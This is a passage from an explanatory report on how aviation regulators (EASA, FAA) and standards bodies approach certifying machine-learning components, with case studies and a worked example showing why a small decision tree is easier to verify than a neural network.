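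They found a partial replacement for traceability. They wrote requirements for the images, listing three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day and three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways offset. They then tagged each image with its conditions, and a tool turned the tags into tables and coverage charts. A reviewer can see from these whether fog has too few images, which nobody could learn from the weights. But the links run only from the requirements to the images, so no one can trace a requirement into the network. A chart that counts each condition separately can also look complete when combinations are missing. The listed conditions form 1,296 combinations, and the 500 FlightGear images cover fewer than half of them.

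Nobody can rule out an unintended function in either network, but the architecture gives a different kind of assurance, because a wrong answer gets past the monitor only if both networks make much the same mistake at once. The strength of this assurance depends on how rarely that happens. The researchers measured how closely the networks' boxes agreed, but not how often both networks were wrong together. Both networks also learned from simulated images, and both training sets could lack a kind of sign that nobody thought to include.

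Requiring both networks to agree makes the aircraft less likely to brake for a sign that isn't there, but more likely to roll past a real one. If each network independently missed one sign in 20, the pair would miss nearly one in ten, because the monitor blocks the output when either network detects nothing. The pilot has to catch the signs the system misses.

A regulator might also object to the lower level for each network. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not allow a reduction simply because a learned component is part of a larger system. Having two different networks and a monitor is a better justification, but the classifier was a research exercise, so no authority had to decide whether it was good enough.

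### The recommended cruise level function

Collins Aerospace, an avionics supplier, took a neural network to a regulator. Its recommended cruise level function suggests the best cruising altitude for an aircraft. A conventional algorithm can work this out but needs a lot of computation, so Collins used a compact neural network instead. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company chose this function as a low-risk trial. The function is level D because the pilot decides whether to follow its recommendations.

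The FAA handles novel designs through issue papers, which record how an applicant will show compliance when the usual guidance does not settle the matter. Collins began by submitting a white paper on three subjects:

- the network's design, its intended use and its operational design domain;
- the training data, how the engineers collected and selected them, and the training procedure, including its tools and settings;
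- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability.

The FAA assessed this material within its existing certification framework. It then agreed with Collins on a method of compliance and recorded the method in an approved issue paper. The agreement applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum standards for particular types of equipment.

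The FAA held the network to the same safety standard as equivalent conventional software, even though the network was only a small part of a larger program. This matters because most learned components will be small parts of something larger. If applicants could submit less evidence for that reason, they could put a network inside a large conventional program and use the program's evidence for both.

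This is stronger evidence than the runway sign classifier provides, because a regulator accepted the argument. However, an issue paper settles how to show compliance and does not approve a product. This one also covers a specific case, so another company cannot assume that the FAA will accept the same evidence for a different function.

The function was also unusually easy to check, because engineers can presumably run the existing algorithm on the ground to get the correct answers, whereas no correct program, even a slow one, exists for finding runway signs in fog.

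### Overarching Properties and the ADIMA study

Instead of fitting a learned component into the DO-178C objectives, an applicant could argue directly that it is fit for certification. The Overarching Properties, which a working group developed with NASA and the FAA, give this argument a structure. An applicant has to establish three properties:

- Intent: the behaviour the engineers have defined is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour people want.
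- Correctness: the implementation does what the engineers defined, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

The applicant breaks each claim into smaller claims until documents such as test reports can support each one directly. Reviewers look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step in the argument.

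In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw applied this approach to ADIMA, a system that uses AI to detect the devices connected to an aircraft's shared computers. Its assurance level again depends on its use, and would be A for emergency lighting and D for ordinary cabin lighting. They also assessed ADIMA against EASA's guidance on machine learning, so their study compares the two approaches.

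Under EASA's guidance, they showed compliance with the development processes and achieved key certification objectives. But many objectives did not apply, because EASA designed the guidance around people who use or supervise an AI system. The Overarching Properties helped them find several defeaters in the machine-learning technology they had used.

Finding more doubts does not make the Overarching Properties a worse method, because a team making an argument has to justify each step, whereas a team working through a list can complete every task without asking whether the tasks are sufficient. Innocuity is likely to be especially hard to establish for a neural network, because its weights produce the behaviour jointly and no one can identify a surplus part.

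The weakness of this approach is that applicants can't know in advance what will satisfy the authority. DO-178C lists the objectives they must meet, whereas an argument succeeds only if the authority finds it convincing. That uncertainty could matter more than the flexibility to a company deciding whether to spend several years on a product.

### Was the traffic detection system approved?

Regulators expected one of the first approvals in Europe to go to a system that uses a camera to detect other aircraft. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said an AI-based traffic detection system could be certified early in 2026. CAPA does not name the manufacturer, but the most likely candidate is Daedalean, a Swiss company that had been working with both EASA and the FAA.

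Daedalean's system uses a neural network to find hazards in camera images and alerts the pilot to them. The version for fixed-wing aircraft, PilotEye, supplements existing traffic-avoidance equipment by looking for hazards such as birds, gliders and parachutes, according to AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots. AIN (2025) reported that for a helicopter version, the company had applied to EASA for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft design.

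The expected certification date moved more than once. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* reported that Daedalean anticipated certification by early 2025. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals of AI systems by the end of 2025. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* suggested that a system that warns of runway overruns might be certified before one that detects traffic. The regulators already had experience with the technology. Daedalean had flight-tested a camera-based landing system in joint research with the FAA, which published a 140-page report on it in 2022.

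There is no public sign that the approval came in early 2026. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) described AI to assist aircrew as "being explored" and listed its guidance, proposed rules and research, but no approved airborne system. EASA would probably have mentioned a first approval, so the application was most likely still open. In January, Destinus (2026) had announced that it had bought Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs and that the civil aviation work would continue alongside faster development for defence.

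Some of the terms that would apply are known even without an approval. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA handles early applications through special conditions and certification review items, which set project-specific requirements. Soudain said that continuous safety assessment would support the traffic detection system once it was in service. Such assessment would help when the inputs in service differ from the test data, but monitoring can detect a difference only after aircraft have encountered it. That limitation is tolerable if the system assists a pilot who is also looking out of the window, but much less tolerable if it flies the aircraft.

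### Low criticality, small models and a human in charge

The runway sign classifier at level D and the cruise level function both succeeded with compact networks that perform low-criticality functions and leave the decision to a pilot. Level D removed the objectives that neural networks cannot meet, and the pilot limited the harm a wrong output could do. Neither case required anyone to show that a network contains no dangerous unintended behaviour, so they are not evidence of whether an applicant could show this at level A or B.

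EASA initially accepts no learned components at those two levels, and the first edition of a new aviation standard for machine learning covers only levels C and D. Research has also concentrated on less critical uses. Luettig and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on AI in aerospace and classified only three of the applications as hazardous. About a third of the applications were for predictive maintenance, which estimates when a part will fail.

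Relying on a pilot also has limits. EASA warns that people may trust an AI system too much or too little, and that putting a human in the loop is not enough by itself. A pilot who gets used to a good traffic detector may look outside less. The detector's misses would then be more dangerous than engineers assumed when they judged its failures to be minor, even though the software had not changed.

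A case outside aviation shows that certification does not always require a human operator. *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety* (Browning, December 2026) reports that a driverless tractor for towing goods around ports and logistics yards has won certification under the EU's new Machinery Regulation. The German testing group TÜV SÜD assessed the tractor's obstacle detection, collision avoidance and cybersecurity. TÜV SÜD says this is the first machinery it has certified in which AI performs safety functions. But unlike an aircraft in flight, a tractor in a yard can usually stop when something is wrong, so its certification provides little evidence about the higher levels in aviation.

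These trials also test only half of the proposal to reuse conventional methods and prefer readable models. The Dmitriev studies and the Collins project apply conventional certification to neural networks, which nobody can read. An altitude recommendation probably depends on a modest number of numerical inputs, which decision trees can handle, so a tree might have been an option. But a level D applicant has little reason to consider one, because the objectives that a readable model might help meet do not apply at that level.

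### What practitioners expect

Outside aviation, many companies are preparing for certification without a detailed standard to follow. In *AI Certification*, Fresz, Brajovic and Huber summarise two German studies involving researchers from the Fraunhofer Institute for Manufacturing Engineering and Automation, and conclude that certification will rely mainly on examining the process that produced an AI system.

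In the first study, the researchers worked with car, finance and food companies and interviewed developers, other employees and certification experts. Many of the companies used a German assessment catalogue of about 160 pages, written for the final assessment. Practitioners found it too long and not much help during development. They wanted specific tools, instructions they could act on and clear performance thresholds, and hoped future standards would supply them.

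The second study consisted of 15 interviews with experts about explainable AI, which is a group of methods meant to show why a model produced a particular output. The experts had used these methods to find errors such as bias and to communicate with each other. But they did not think the methods could establish whether a model is safe to use, partly because it is difficult or impossible to judge objectively how good an explanation is.

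An assessor can always ask how a team built its model, even when nobody can interpret the model itself, but the answer is weak evidence that the model is safe. Fifteen interviews are also a small sample, and they record what experts expect rather than what an authority has accepted. When asked what might do more for certification, the experts found formal verification and models that are transparent by design most promising.

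## What do the new rules for AI ask for, and do they favour readable models?

The new aviation texts on AI classify components by how engineers produced them rather than by how easily people can read them, so a decision tree fitted to data comes under the same rules as a neural network. Being readable can still help the tree meet individual provisions, mainly those on explaining a model's output, but it helps less than one would expect from the arguments for readable models.

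### From development assurance to learning assurance

Learning assurance extends development assurance, the planned search for errors, to the data and the training. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), EASA adds that the component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, be robust, and generalise, which means performing adequately on new data.

EASA applies these demands to the "AI/ML constituent", its term for the model and the ordinary software that prepares the model's inputs and processes its outputs. Conventional standards still apply to the rest of the system.

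Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with the left stroke running down from requirements to code and the right stroke running back up through tests at each level to the requirements. A joint project by EASA and Daedalean turned the V into a W, with one V for producing the model and another for putting it on the device. An invented advisory function can illustrate the stages. The crew would use it to check whether a runway is long enough to stop on, given the landing weight, approach speed, wind and runway surface condition. Its model could be a decision tree or a neural network.

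The engineers begin with the requirements for the constituent, which cover safety, security, function, operation and interfaces, and include detecting inputs from outside the operational design domain. They define that domain parameter by parameter, for example landing weights from 40 to 80 tonnes and surfaces that are dry, wet or covered in snow. They trace each parameter to the conditions in which the whole system will operate. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, a 2026 paper, calls this domain crucial to the developer's argument because it guides how engineers select, collect and prepare the data.

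Next, in data management, the engineers specify how complete, accurate and correctly labelled the data must be, and check the data against those requirements. If heavy landings on snow are within the domain, the data must include enough of them. The engineers also record how each version of the model was produced, from the raw data through preparation and training. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that this record lets engineers and auditors find the root cause of an anomaly. This traceability differs from that in DO-178C because it connects a model to its data, not a parameter to a requirement.

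The engineers then choose the type of model, the training method and the measures of performance, and train the model. This is the point at which they decide between a tree and a network. Afterwards they verify the result on independent data, and EASA expects them to go back and repeat earlier stages many times. One objective calls for quantified bounds on generalisation, which are the statistical guarantees described earlier, with a margin ε and a confidence of 1 − δ. For a test set of n independent examples that played no part in training, a standard result gives

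ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

With 10,000 test landings and 95% confidence, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points. That is useful for an advisory function but far too wide for a level A function.

After learning verification, the middle peak of the W, engineers convert the trained model into software or hardware for the aircraft (the second downstroke) and test the converted model, called the inference model, on the device (the final upstroke). According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the draft international standard recognises that engineers cannot check the converted model against the trained one on separate pieces of software or hardware, and have to do so after integrating the model into the larger software or system. DO-178C tests can show that the code matches its description, but the description may already differ from the trained model. For example, if the aircraft computer stores numbers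 less precisely than the training computer did, the model's output for a landing close to the limit could change from "too short" to "long enough".

The last stages are an independent verification of the data and the learning, a check of the constituent against its requirements, and a check of the whole system. In service, the system must record data so that the applicant can monitor its performance and investigators can reconstruct an accident. A later change to the device or its development tools requires an analysis of which evidence still holds.

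Learning assurance requires the applicant to produce results about the frozen model as well as follow an orderly process. But EASA concedes that current technology may not be able to meet some of its objectives, and that it cannot yet say how an applicant might comply with several of them at the highest levels. This is why it initially excludes levels A and B. For unsupervised learning, where the data have no labels, it initially accepts only level D.

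### What has been published by December 2026?

Aviation has several drafts and no binding rules written specifically for learned components. The main texts stand as follows.

| Text | Latest status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 as guidance | Mainly supervised learning; AI that assists people or works with them |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed in March 2026; responses pending in September | General requirements for data-driven AI that assists people or works with them |
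| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed in August 2026 | Adds symbolic AI, reinforcement learning and advanced automation |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 | Supervised learning completed before use, at levels C and D |

A notice of proposed amendment (NPA) is the form in which EASA publishes draft rules. EASA wrote this one in response to the EU's AI Act, and it sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Two of its limits apply to every kind of model. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that it will at first restrict how critical an AI system may be, and that it will not allow a safety-related system to keep learning in operation. A new version must be trained on the ground and then go through a controlled change.

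The notice is the first of two planned proposals. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that the second, due in 2026, would adapt the general framework to the existing regulations for each part of aviation. In September 2026, Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* still described the second proposal as forthcoming.

Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper (EASA, 2026) adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicit logic or stored knowledge. It also adds advanced automation, in which a person may supervise remotely or not be present at all. EASA calls Issue 03 the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap, so further detail should come through rulemaking.

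ED-324/ARP6983 would do the most to give applicants a list of objectives comparable to DO-178C's, but it has not yet been published. A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, has been working on machine learning since 2019. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft and gives 7 December 2026 as the date of the next meeting. Publication has already slipped past the June 2026 target given in the committee's August 2025 presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), which also reported about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot. The reports with worked use cases and supporting information are not due until June 2027.

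The first issue of the standard will have a narrow scope. An applicant cannot use it if the hazard assessment gives a function a level above C. It also leaves out information security and human factors, which the committee is handling separately. After publication, EASA and the FAA must each recognise the standard before it becomes an accepted means of compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's conditions include keeping air traffic management within the standard's scope.

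### The FAA's route

EASA writes general guidance and then applies it to products, while the FAA agrees on evidence for particular products first and generalises later. They differ partly in timing, because their technical demands overlap a good deal. The FAA's six characteristics of a trained model, listed earlier, include expected error, sensitivity and data completeness. EASA asks for bounds on generalisation, robustness to small changes of input, and data that represent the operational design domain. An applicant could probably use much the same tests for both.

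The greater difference is in what the applicant knows beforehand. A company following EASA's guidance can read the objectives before it chooses a model, even if nobody has yet settled how to meet some of them. With the FAA, it has to negotiate what evidence its own case needs, as Collins did for the cruise level function. Bezzecchi and colleagues worry that companies will have to do the work twice, and that the cost could rule out machine learning for some products.

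The FAA's approach may still be better for a readable model. Under its roadmap, applicants are to use existing safety processes except where those are clearly inadequate. People usually argue that DO-178C is inadequate because no one can read a network's weights as low-level requirements. In a small tree, each path from the first test to a leaf can be written as a condition and an output, such as "if the runway is wet and the landing weight is above 62 tonnes, report that it is too short". A programmer could write code from that sentence, and a tester could derive a test from it. An applicant could therefore argue that much of the conventional process still works. The Collins agreement concerned a network, so it does not show whether the FAA would accept this argument.

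### Rules outside aviation

A scheme that classifies AI by what engineers can demonstrate would suit a tree better than one that asks where the model came from. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI, has such a scheme. It divides AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review the technology using existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not sufficient, but engineers can identify the properties the technology needs and methods for achieving them.
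- Class III: existing standards are not sufficient, and engineers cannot identify a satisfactory set of properties and methods either.

The report combines these classes with usage levels, which describe the AI's role. The levels range from AI that can make decisions within a safety function to AI that is separated well enough to have no effect on safety.

A small decision tree is a good candidate for Class I, the lowest class, if reviewers can check each rule against a written requirement. A tree that is too large to review, or that contains thresholds no requirement explains, does not belong there. Even in Class I, engineers still have to meet the full conventional standards. A technical report gives only information and guidance, but the successor project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to supply requirements, with guidance and examples in separate parts.

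For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 adapts existing safety standards to AI, building on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. The second kind matters a great deal for learned components, because a model can run without a fault and still be wrong about what is on the road.

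The EU AI Act, which applies across sectors, treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an independent assessment under certain EU laws. The developer must then meet requirements for risk management, data, transparency and human oversight. As first adopted, the Act applied these requirements to such products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

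For aircraft, the Act's requirements apply through EASA's rules instead, because Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. This is why EASA wrote NPA 2025-07. The timetable for a learned component in an aircraft therefore depends mainly on how quickly EASA finishes its two proposals.

### Is a learned tree machine learning or ordinary software?

Under EASA's definitions, a decision tree that engineers have fitted to data almost certainly counts as machine learning, however easy it is to read. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation by agency representative Waller, defines machine learning as algorithms whose performance improves as they are exposed to data. Its examples include regression analysis, which can be as simple as fitting a line through points, so fitting a tree to data should count too.

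A learned decision tree does not seem to fit Waller's definition of symbolic AI, which is solving problems by drawing inferences from a logic or knowledge base, as an expert system does. The tree contains explicit rules, but the aircraft computer only follows them and draws no further inferences. The boundary is not entirely clear, because Waller's list of symbolic methods includes inductive logic programming, which can derive logical rules from examples. Even so, calling a tree symbolic AI would not make it ordinary software. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, a 2026 blog post on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, EASA distinguishes symbolic AI from conventional programs whose rules people have written by hand and can trace, and gives symbolic AI its own assurance process.

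A decision tree that engineers write by hand from requirements is ordinary software, and Issue 02 confirms that it does not target rule-based algorithms that authorities have already certified. The AI Act's recitals similarly exclude systems that rely only on rules defined by people to carry out operations automatically.

The difficult case lies between the two. Suppose engineers train a tree for the runway function, read it, and copy its rules into a requirements document for a programmer to code by hand. If they can justify the 62-tonne threshold from braking physics, the design doesn't depend on the data, and the conventional process seems adequate. If they kept 62 only because it fitted the data best, the copied requirement doesn't show where the number came from. An error in the landing records would still end up in the aircraft, and nobody would have carried out the data checks that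 could have found it. Issue 02 leaves the exact boundary for EASA to define later. A sensible boundary would depend on whether the engineers can justify the rules without the data, since otherwise an applicant could avoid learning assurance by retyping the model.

The committee behind ED-324 says machine learning needs a new standard because people cannot directly understand a model's complex design or trace its low-level design to functional needs. People can understand a small tree directly, but they still cannot trace its low-level design to functional needs, so treating it as machine learning is mostly right. The blanket exclusion of machine learning from levels A and B is less well justified. EASA excludes those levels because methods are missing for some difficult objectives, and a few of these, such as robustness, may be much easier to meet for a small tree. Others, such as showing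 that the data are complete, are no easier.

EASA's exclusion of learned components from levels A and B also removes much of the practical reason for choosing a decision tree, because a readable model would be most valuable at those levels. Readability helps little at level D, for the reason given earlier, so it could make a difference only at level C.

### What a readable model gains

Decision trees benefit most from the requirements on explainability, which EASA defines as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, in suitable detail and at the right time, on how an AI application produces its results. EASA separates the needs of developers, certifiers and accident investigators, who want to see the inner workings, from those of pilots, who need only what helps with the flight. A small tree is close to ideal for developers, certifiers and investigators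 because they can follow the exact sequence of tests behind any output. The benefit is smaller for pilots, since other software could also produce a helpful message such as "Too short: wet runway, heavy aircraft".

EASA does not require a readable model even here. Bezzecchi and colleagues list a more interpretable architecture as one of several options, which also include heatmaps that show the parts of an image that most influenced a network, and methods that extract approximate rules from a network. If engineers still cannot gain full insight into the model, EASA expects additional safety measures to deal with the remaining risk, so an unreadable model can still qualify. A tree might save an applicant that extra work.

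Some pilots want a stricter rule. The European Cockpit Association, which represents them, told Halldale that black-box systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Such a rule would strongly favour decision trees, but it would also exclude most image recognition, including systems that could warn a pilot about an aircraft nobody has seen. EASA aims only to open the black box "as much as practicable", which is reasonable for assistance at the lower levels, where the pilot can compensate for some errors.

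The demand for generalisation bounds gives simple models a second, smaller advantage. The margin of 1.4 percentage points came from a separate test set, so it is the same for a tree and a network. If the engineers want a bound from the training data instead, they have to allow for the number of different models that training could have chosen. For a finite number M of possible models, the margin becomes

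ε = √( (ln M + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

Suppose the runway tree has seven tests, each using one of four inputs and one of 100 thresholds, and eight leaves that each hold one of two answers. Then M is 400⁷ × 2⁸, and 10,000 training examples give a margin of about 5 percentage points. A small network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each has up to 2³²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, and the same formula gives a margin of more than 100 points, which is too wide to rule out any error rate. Researchers have tighter bounds for networks, but this formula gives the tree a large advantage. That advantage matters mainly when data are too scarce to set aside a large test set, because a large test set gives a tighter margin for both models.

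Neither advantage lowers the assurance level, since Issue 02 allows no reduction within the AI/ML constituent. The blog post on Proposed Issue 03 describes one planned exception, which would lower the level by one for AI that demonstrably makes operations safer overall. A dedicated EASA board would decide whether to grant the reduction, which would never apply to catastrophic failures. Because the reduction would depend on the system's benefit to safety, an accurate network could qualify where a readable but less accurate tree did not.

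Applicants may still move towards readable models without a formal reward. EASA observes in Issue 02 that most industry proposals use machine learning, but that high safety standards are pushing some applicants towards knowledge-based methods.

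## Why is a single decision tree easier to certify than a neural network?

Engineers usually choose a model for its accuracy and then look for evidence that it is safe. Delseny and colleagues also tried the reverse, which they call backward analysis. They started with models whose properties would help certification, then asked which problems those models could solve, with what guarantees and within what limits.

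They had also looked for conventional systems that had been certified despite posing similar difficulties. One example is the Kalman filter, which estimates an aircraft's position from noisy measurements and depends heavily on empirical data. But in aviation, confidence in these filters comes from a detailed standard for that one function, so following the precedent would mean writing a new standard for every learned function.

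Backward analysis looks more promising, and decision trees are its first example. Delseny and colleagues note that the paths from a tree's root (its first test) to its leaves explain its outputs and give programmers a comprehensive set of low-level requirements. Of the eight properties they want in a learned component, a tree's structure helps most with explainability and verifiability, but it doesn't improve the quality of the data.

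### How training grows a tree

Most programs that learn decision trees are greedy, meaning they choose one test at a time and never revise it. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The program starts with all the training examples, tries each input and threshold, and keeps the test that best separates the labels. It then repeats this on the examples on each side of the threshold. A group of examples becomes a leaf when it has only one label or the tree reaches a size limit, and the leaf outputs the group's most common label.

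A common measure of separation is Gini impurity. For a group of n examples, of which a proportion p have one label and the rest have another, the weighted impurity is

n × (1 − p² − (1 − p)²)

Suppose engineers have 100 battery records, 80 labelled CONTINUE and 20 labelled CUT, with a total impurity of 32. One test splits them into 50 records labelled CONTINUE and 50 mixed records, 30 CONTINUE and 20 CUT, which lowers the total impurity to 24. The number of errors stays at 20, because CONTINUE is still the most common label on both sides. A greedy program that counted only errors would therefore rate this test as no improvement, even though half the records now need no further tests.

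An optimal learner instead searches all the trees within a size limit for the one that makes the fewest errors on the training data. This problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Programs can still handle hundreds of thousands of examples, because once they fix the first test they can optimise the two subtrees separately, and they store the solutions to recurring subproblems.

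Van der Linden and colleagues compared greedy and optimal trees on 109 datasets. When both were limited to three, four or five tests in a row, the optimal trees were on average 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points more accurate on new examples. Greedy trees with no such limit were marginally more accurate than optimal trees of depth five, but five times as large, and adding more data did not close the gap in size. For certification, size matters more than a point or two of accuracy, because someone has to review every leaf as a requirement. The extra computing for an optimal tree is done only once, on the ground.

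### A battery cut-off as five requirements

An invented controller protects a battery from overheating. Its inputs are the temperature T, from −20 to 100 °C, and the rate r at which the temperature is rising, from 0 to 10 °C per minute. It can let the battery CONTINUE as it is, REDUCE the current, or CUT the battery off. Training has produced this tree:

- If T is at most 60, test whether r is at most 5.
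  - If it is, CONTINUE.
  - If it is not, test whether T is at most 40. If so, REDUCE; otherwise, CUT.
- If T is above 60, test whether r is at most 1. If so, REDUCE; otherwise, CUT.

The tree has five leaves, and each one translates directly into a low-level requirement.

| Leaf | Leaf region | Area | Low-level requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20 ≤ T ≤ 60, 0 ≤ r ≤ 5 | 80 × 5 = 400 | If T is at most 60 and r is at most 5, output CONTINUE |
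| 2 | −20 ≤ T ≤ 40, 5 < r ≤ 10 | 60 × 5 = 300 | If T is at most 40 and r is above 5, output REDUCE |
| 3 | 40 < T ≤ 60, 5 < r ≤ 10 | 20 × 5 = 100 | If T is above 40 but at most 60 and r is above 5, output CUT |
| 4 | 60 < T ≤ 100, 0 ≤ r ≤ 1 | 40 × 1 = 40 | If T is above 60 and r is at most 1, output REDUCE |
| 5 | 60 < T ≤ 100, 1 < r ≤ 10 | 40 × 9 = 360 | If T is above 60 and r is above 1, output CUT |

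The regions cannot overlap, because any two leaves lie on opposite sides of some threshold. They also cover the whole domain, since every input passes or fails each test it meets and so ends in a leaf. Their areas add up to the area of the domain (120 × 10 = 1,200), which confirms this.

Exactly one requirement therefore applies to each input in the domain. Reviewers of handwritten requirements have to search for gaps and contradictions, but the structure of a tree rules them out. This guarantee does not cover a broken sensor. Delseny and colleagues list the inability to handle missing data as a drawback of trees, so the controller needs a separate check that both readings are present and within range.

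### Coverage and running time

If a programmer writes the tree as nested "if" statements, the code contains four decisions with one condition each. When a decision has only one condition, testing it as both true and false also shows that the condition changes the outcome, so decision coverage and MC/DC are the same for this program. Five tests, one in each leaf region, achieve both. With only four tests, the engineers would know which leaf had not been visited.

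Coverage is a weaker check on the thresholds. If the programmer typed 45 instead of 40, five tests at the centres of the regions would still pass, so engineers would also need tests on each side of every threshold. Delseny and colleagues point out that testing would give much more confidence if engineers could divide the inputs into classes where any test in a class would find the same fault. They do not see how to do this for a neural network. In a tree, the leaf regions are such classes for a wrong output, but not for a wrong threshold.

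The coverage result also depends on how the programmer writes the tree. If the code kept the thresholds in a table and stepped through them with a short loop, a few tests would cover the loop whatever the table contained. A neural network has the same weakness. The applicant would have to verify the table itself, which is realistic with four thresholds.

The tree makes at most three comparisons per run, so its longest running time is easy to calculate. This is only a modest advantage, because a neural network of fixed size also does a predictable amount of arithmetic.

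### Checking a safety requirement

Suppose the safety engineers require the controller to output CUT whenever T is above 80. This requirement covers the box 80 < T ≤ 100, 0 ≤ r ≤ 10, and they can verify it by checking that every leaf region that overlaps the box outputs CUT.

Leaves 1, 2 and 3 cover only temperatures of 60 °C or below, so they do not overlap the box. Leaf 5 overlaps it and outputs CUT, as required. Leaf 4 also overlaps it, where T is above 80 and r is at most 1, but outputs REDUCE. Any input in that overlap, such as T = 90 and r = 0.5, is a counterexample.

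Tests could easily have missed this fault. The overlap has an area of 20, so a test chosen at random from the domain has a one in 60 chance of landing in it. Tests written from the leaf requirements can show that the code matches the tree, but not that the tree is safe. They would not find this fault, because leaf 4's requirement specifies REDUCE as the correct output.

The engineers can repair the tree by splitting leaf 4 at 80 °C. The part from 60 to 80 still outputs REDUCE, and the part above 80 now outputs CUT. When they repeat the check, only the new leaf and leaf 5 overlap the box, and both output CUT, so the requirement now holds for every input in the domain. The longest path still has three comparisons, and the number of coverage tests rises from five to six.

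The same method works for any tree of this kind and any requirement that limits the outputs allowed within a box:

1. Start at the root with the whole domain, and narrow it at each test to find the region of every leaf.
2. Intersect each leaf region with the requirement's box by taking the higher of the two lower limits and the lower of the two upper limits for each input.
3. If the intersection contains any inputs and the leaf's output is not allowed, report one of them as a counterexample.
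4. If no leaf fails, the requirement holds.

The method is sound because the leaf regions cover the whole domain, and complete because every counterexample is a real input. For a tree with L leaves and n inputs, it takes about L × n steps, so the running time grows in proportion to the number of leaves. A tree with a million leaves and ten inputs needs about ten million small steps, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds.

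In *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019), Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani present VoTE, a verifier built on this principle. VoTE also handles ensembles, but it then has to consider combinations of leaves from different trees, so the amount of computation can grow much faster than for a single tree. For single trees, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani cite an experiment in which Bastani and colleagues trained a neural network to play the video game Pong and extracted a decision tree from it. A general-purpose solver proved properties of the tree within seconds, and the tree was significantly easier to verify than the network.

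Some requirements compare two inputs instead of restricting one, and these take more computation to check. For example, a hotter battery must never get a milder response than a cooler one warming at the same rate. A simple method compares every pair of leaves, which means ten pairs for the original battery tree but about 500 billion for a tree with a million leaves.

The battery tree meets this requirement, but comparing its leaves also shows a potential problem. At r = 3, a rise from 60 to 60.1 °C changes the output from CONTINUE straight to CUT, so slight sensor noise could disconnect the battery. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani observe that every classifier has boundaries where a tiny change in input alters the output. In a small tree, engineers can list all of these boundaries and decide which ones matter.

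### Why the same check is hard for a neural network

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares types of model with yes-or-no inputs and outputs by how hard it is to answer questions about their outputs. It reports these results for trees and neural networks.

| Question | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| If some inputs are fixed, does the output stay the same whatever the others are? | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
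| Can changing at most k inputs alter the output? | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| If some inputs are fixed, how many combinations of the others give a "yes"? | Polynomial time | #P-complete |
| Are k or fewer of the inputs enough to guarantee this output? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known method always finds one quickly. For a coNP-complete problem, it can quickly check a counterexample, but no known method always confirms quickly that none exists. Researchers believe that the two remaining classes, #P and Σ₂ᵖ, are harder still.

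The first question in the table is closest to the battery requirement, which restricts T and lets r vary. This question is hard to answer for neural networks because a network can imitate any logic circuit. If a and b are each 0 or 1, a neuron that computes max(0, a + b − 1) outputs 1 only when both are 1, which makes it an AND gate. A neuron that computes max(0, 1 − a) is a NOT gate. A method that could quickly check every network could therefore quickly check every logic circuit, and nobody knows of such a method.

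Decision trees can represent the same functions as neural networks, but sometimes only by becoming enormous. For example, a tree that reports whether an odd number of 20 switches are on needs 2²⁰ leaves, or about a million, because changing any one switch changes the answer and so every path has to test all 20. A small network can compute the same function. Checking a tree is fast relative to its size, so this advantage is useful only for problems that a tree of manageable size can solve.

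Decision trees are good candidates when a problem has a few inputs with a physical meaning and a modest number of thresholds describes the right behaviour well enough, as in the battery controller. They are poorly suited to finding a runway in an image, because a threshold on one pixel means almost nothing.

The hardness results describe the worst case, but an applicant has to verify only one particular network, which may be much easier. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computational complexity measures how well people understand a model.

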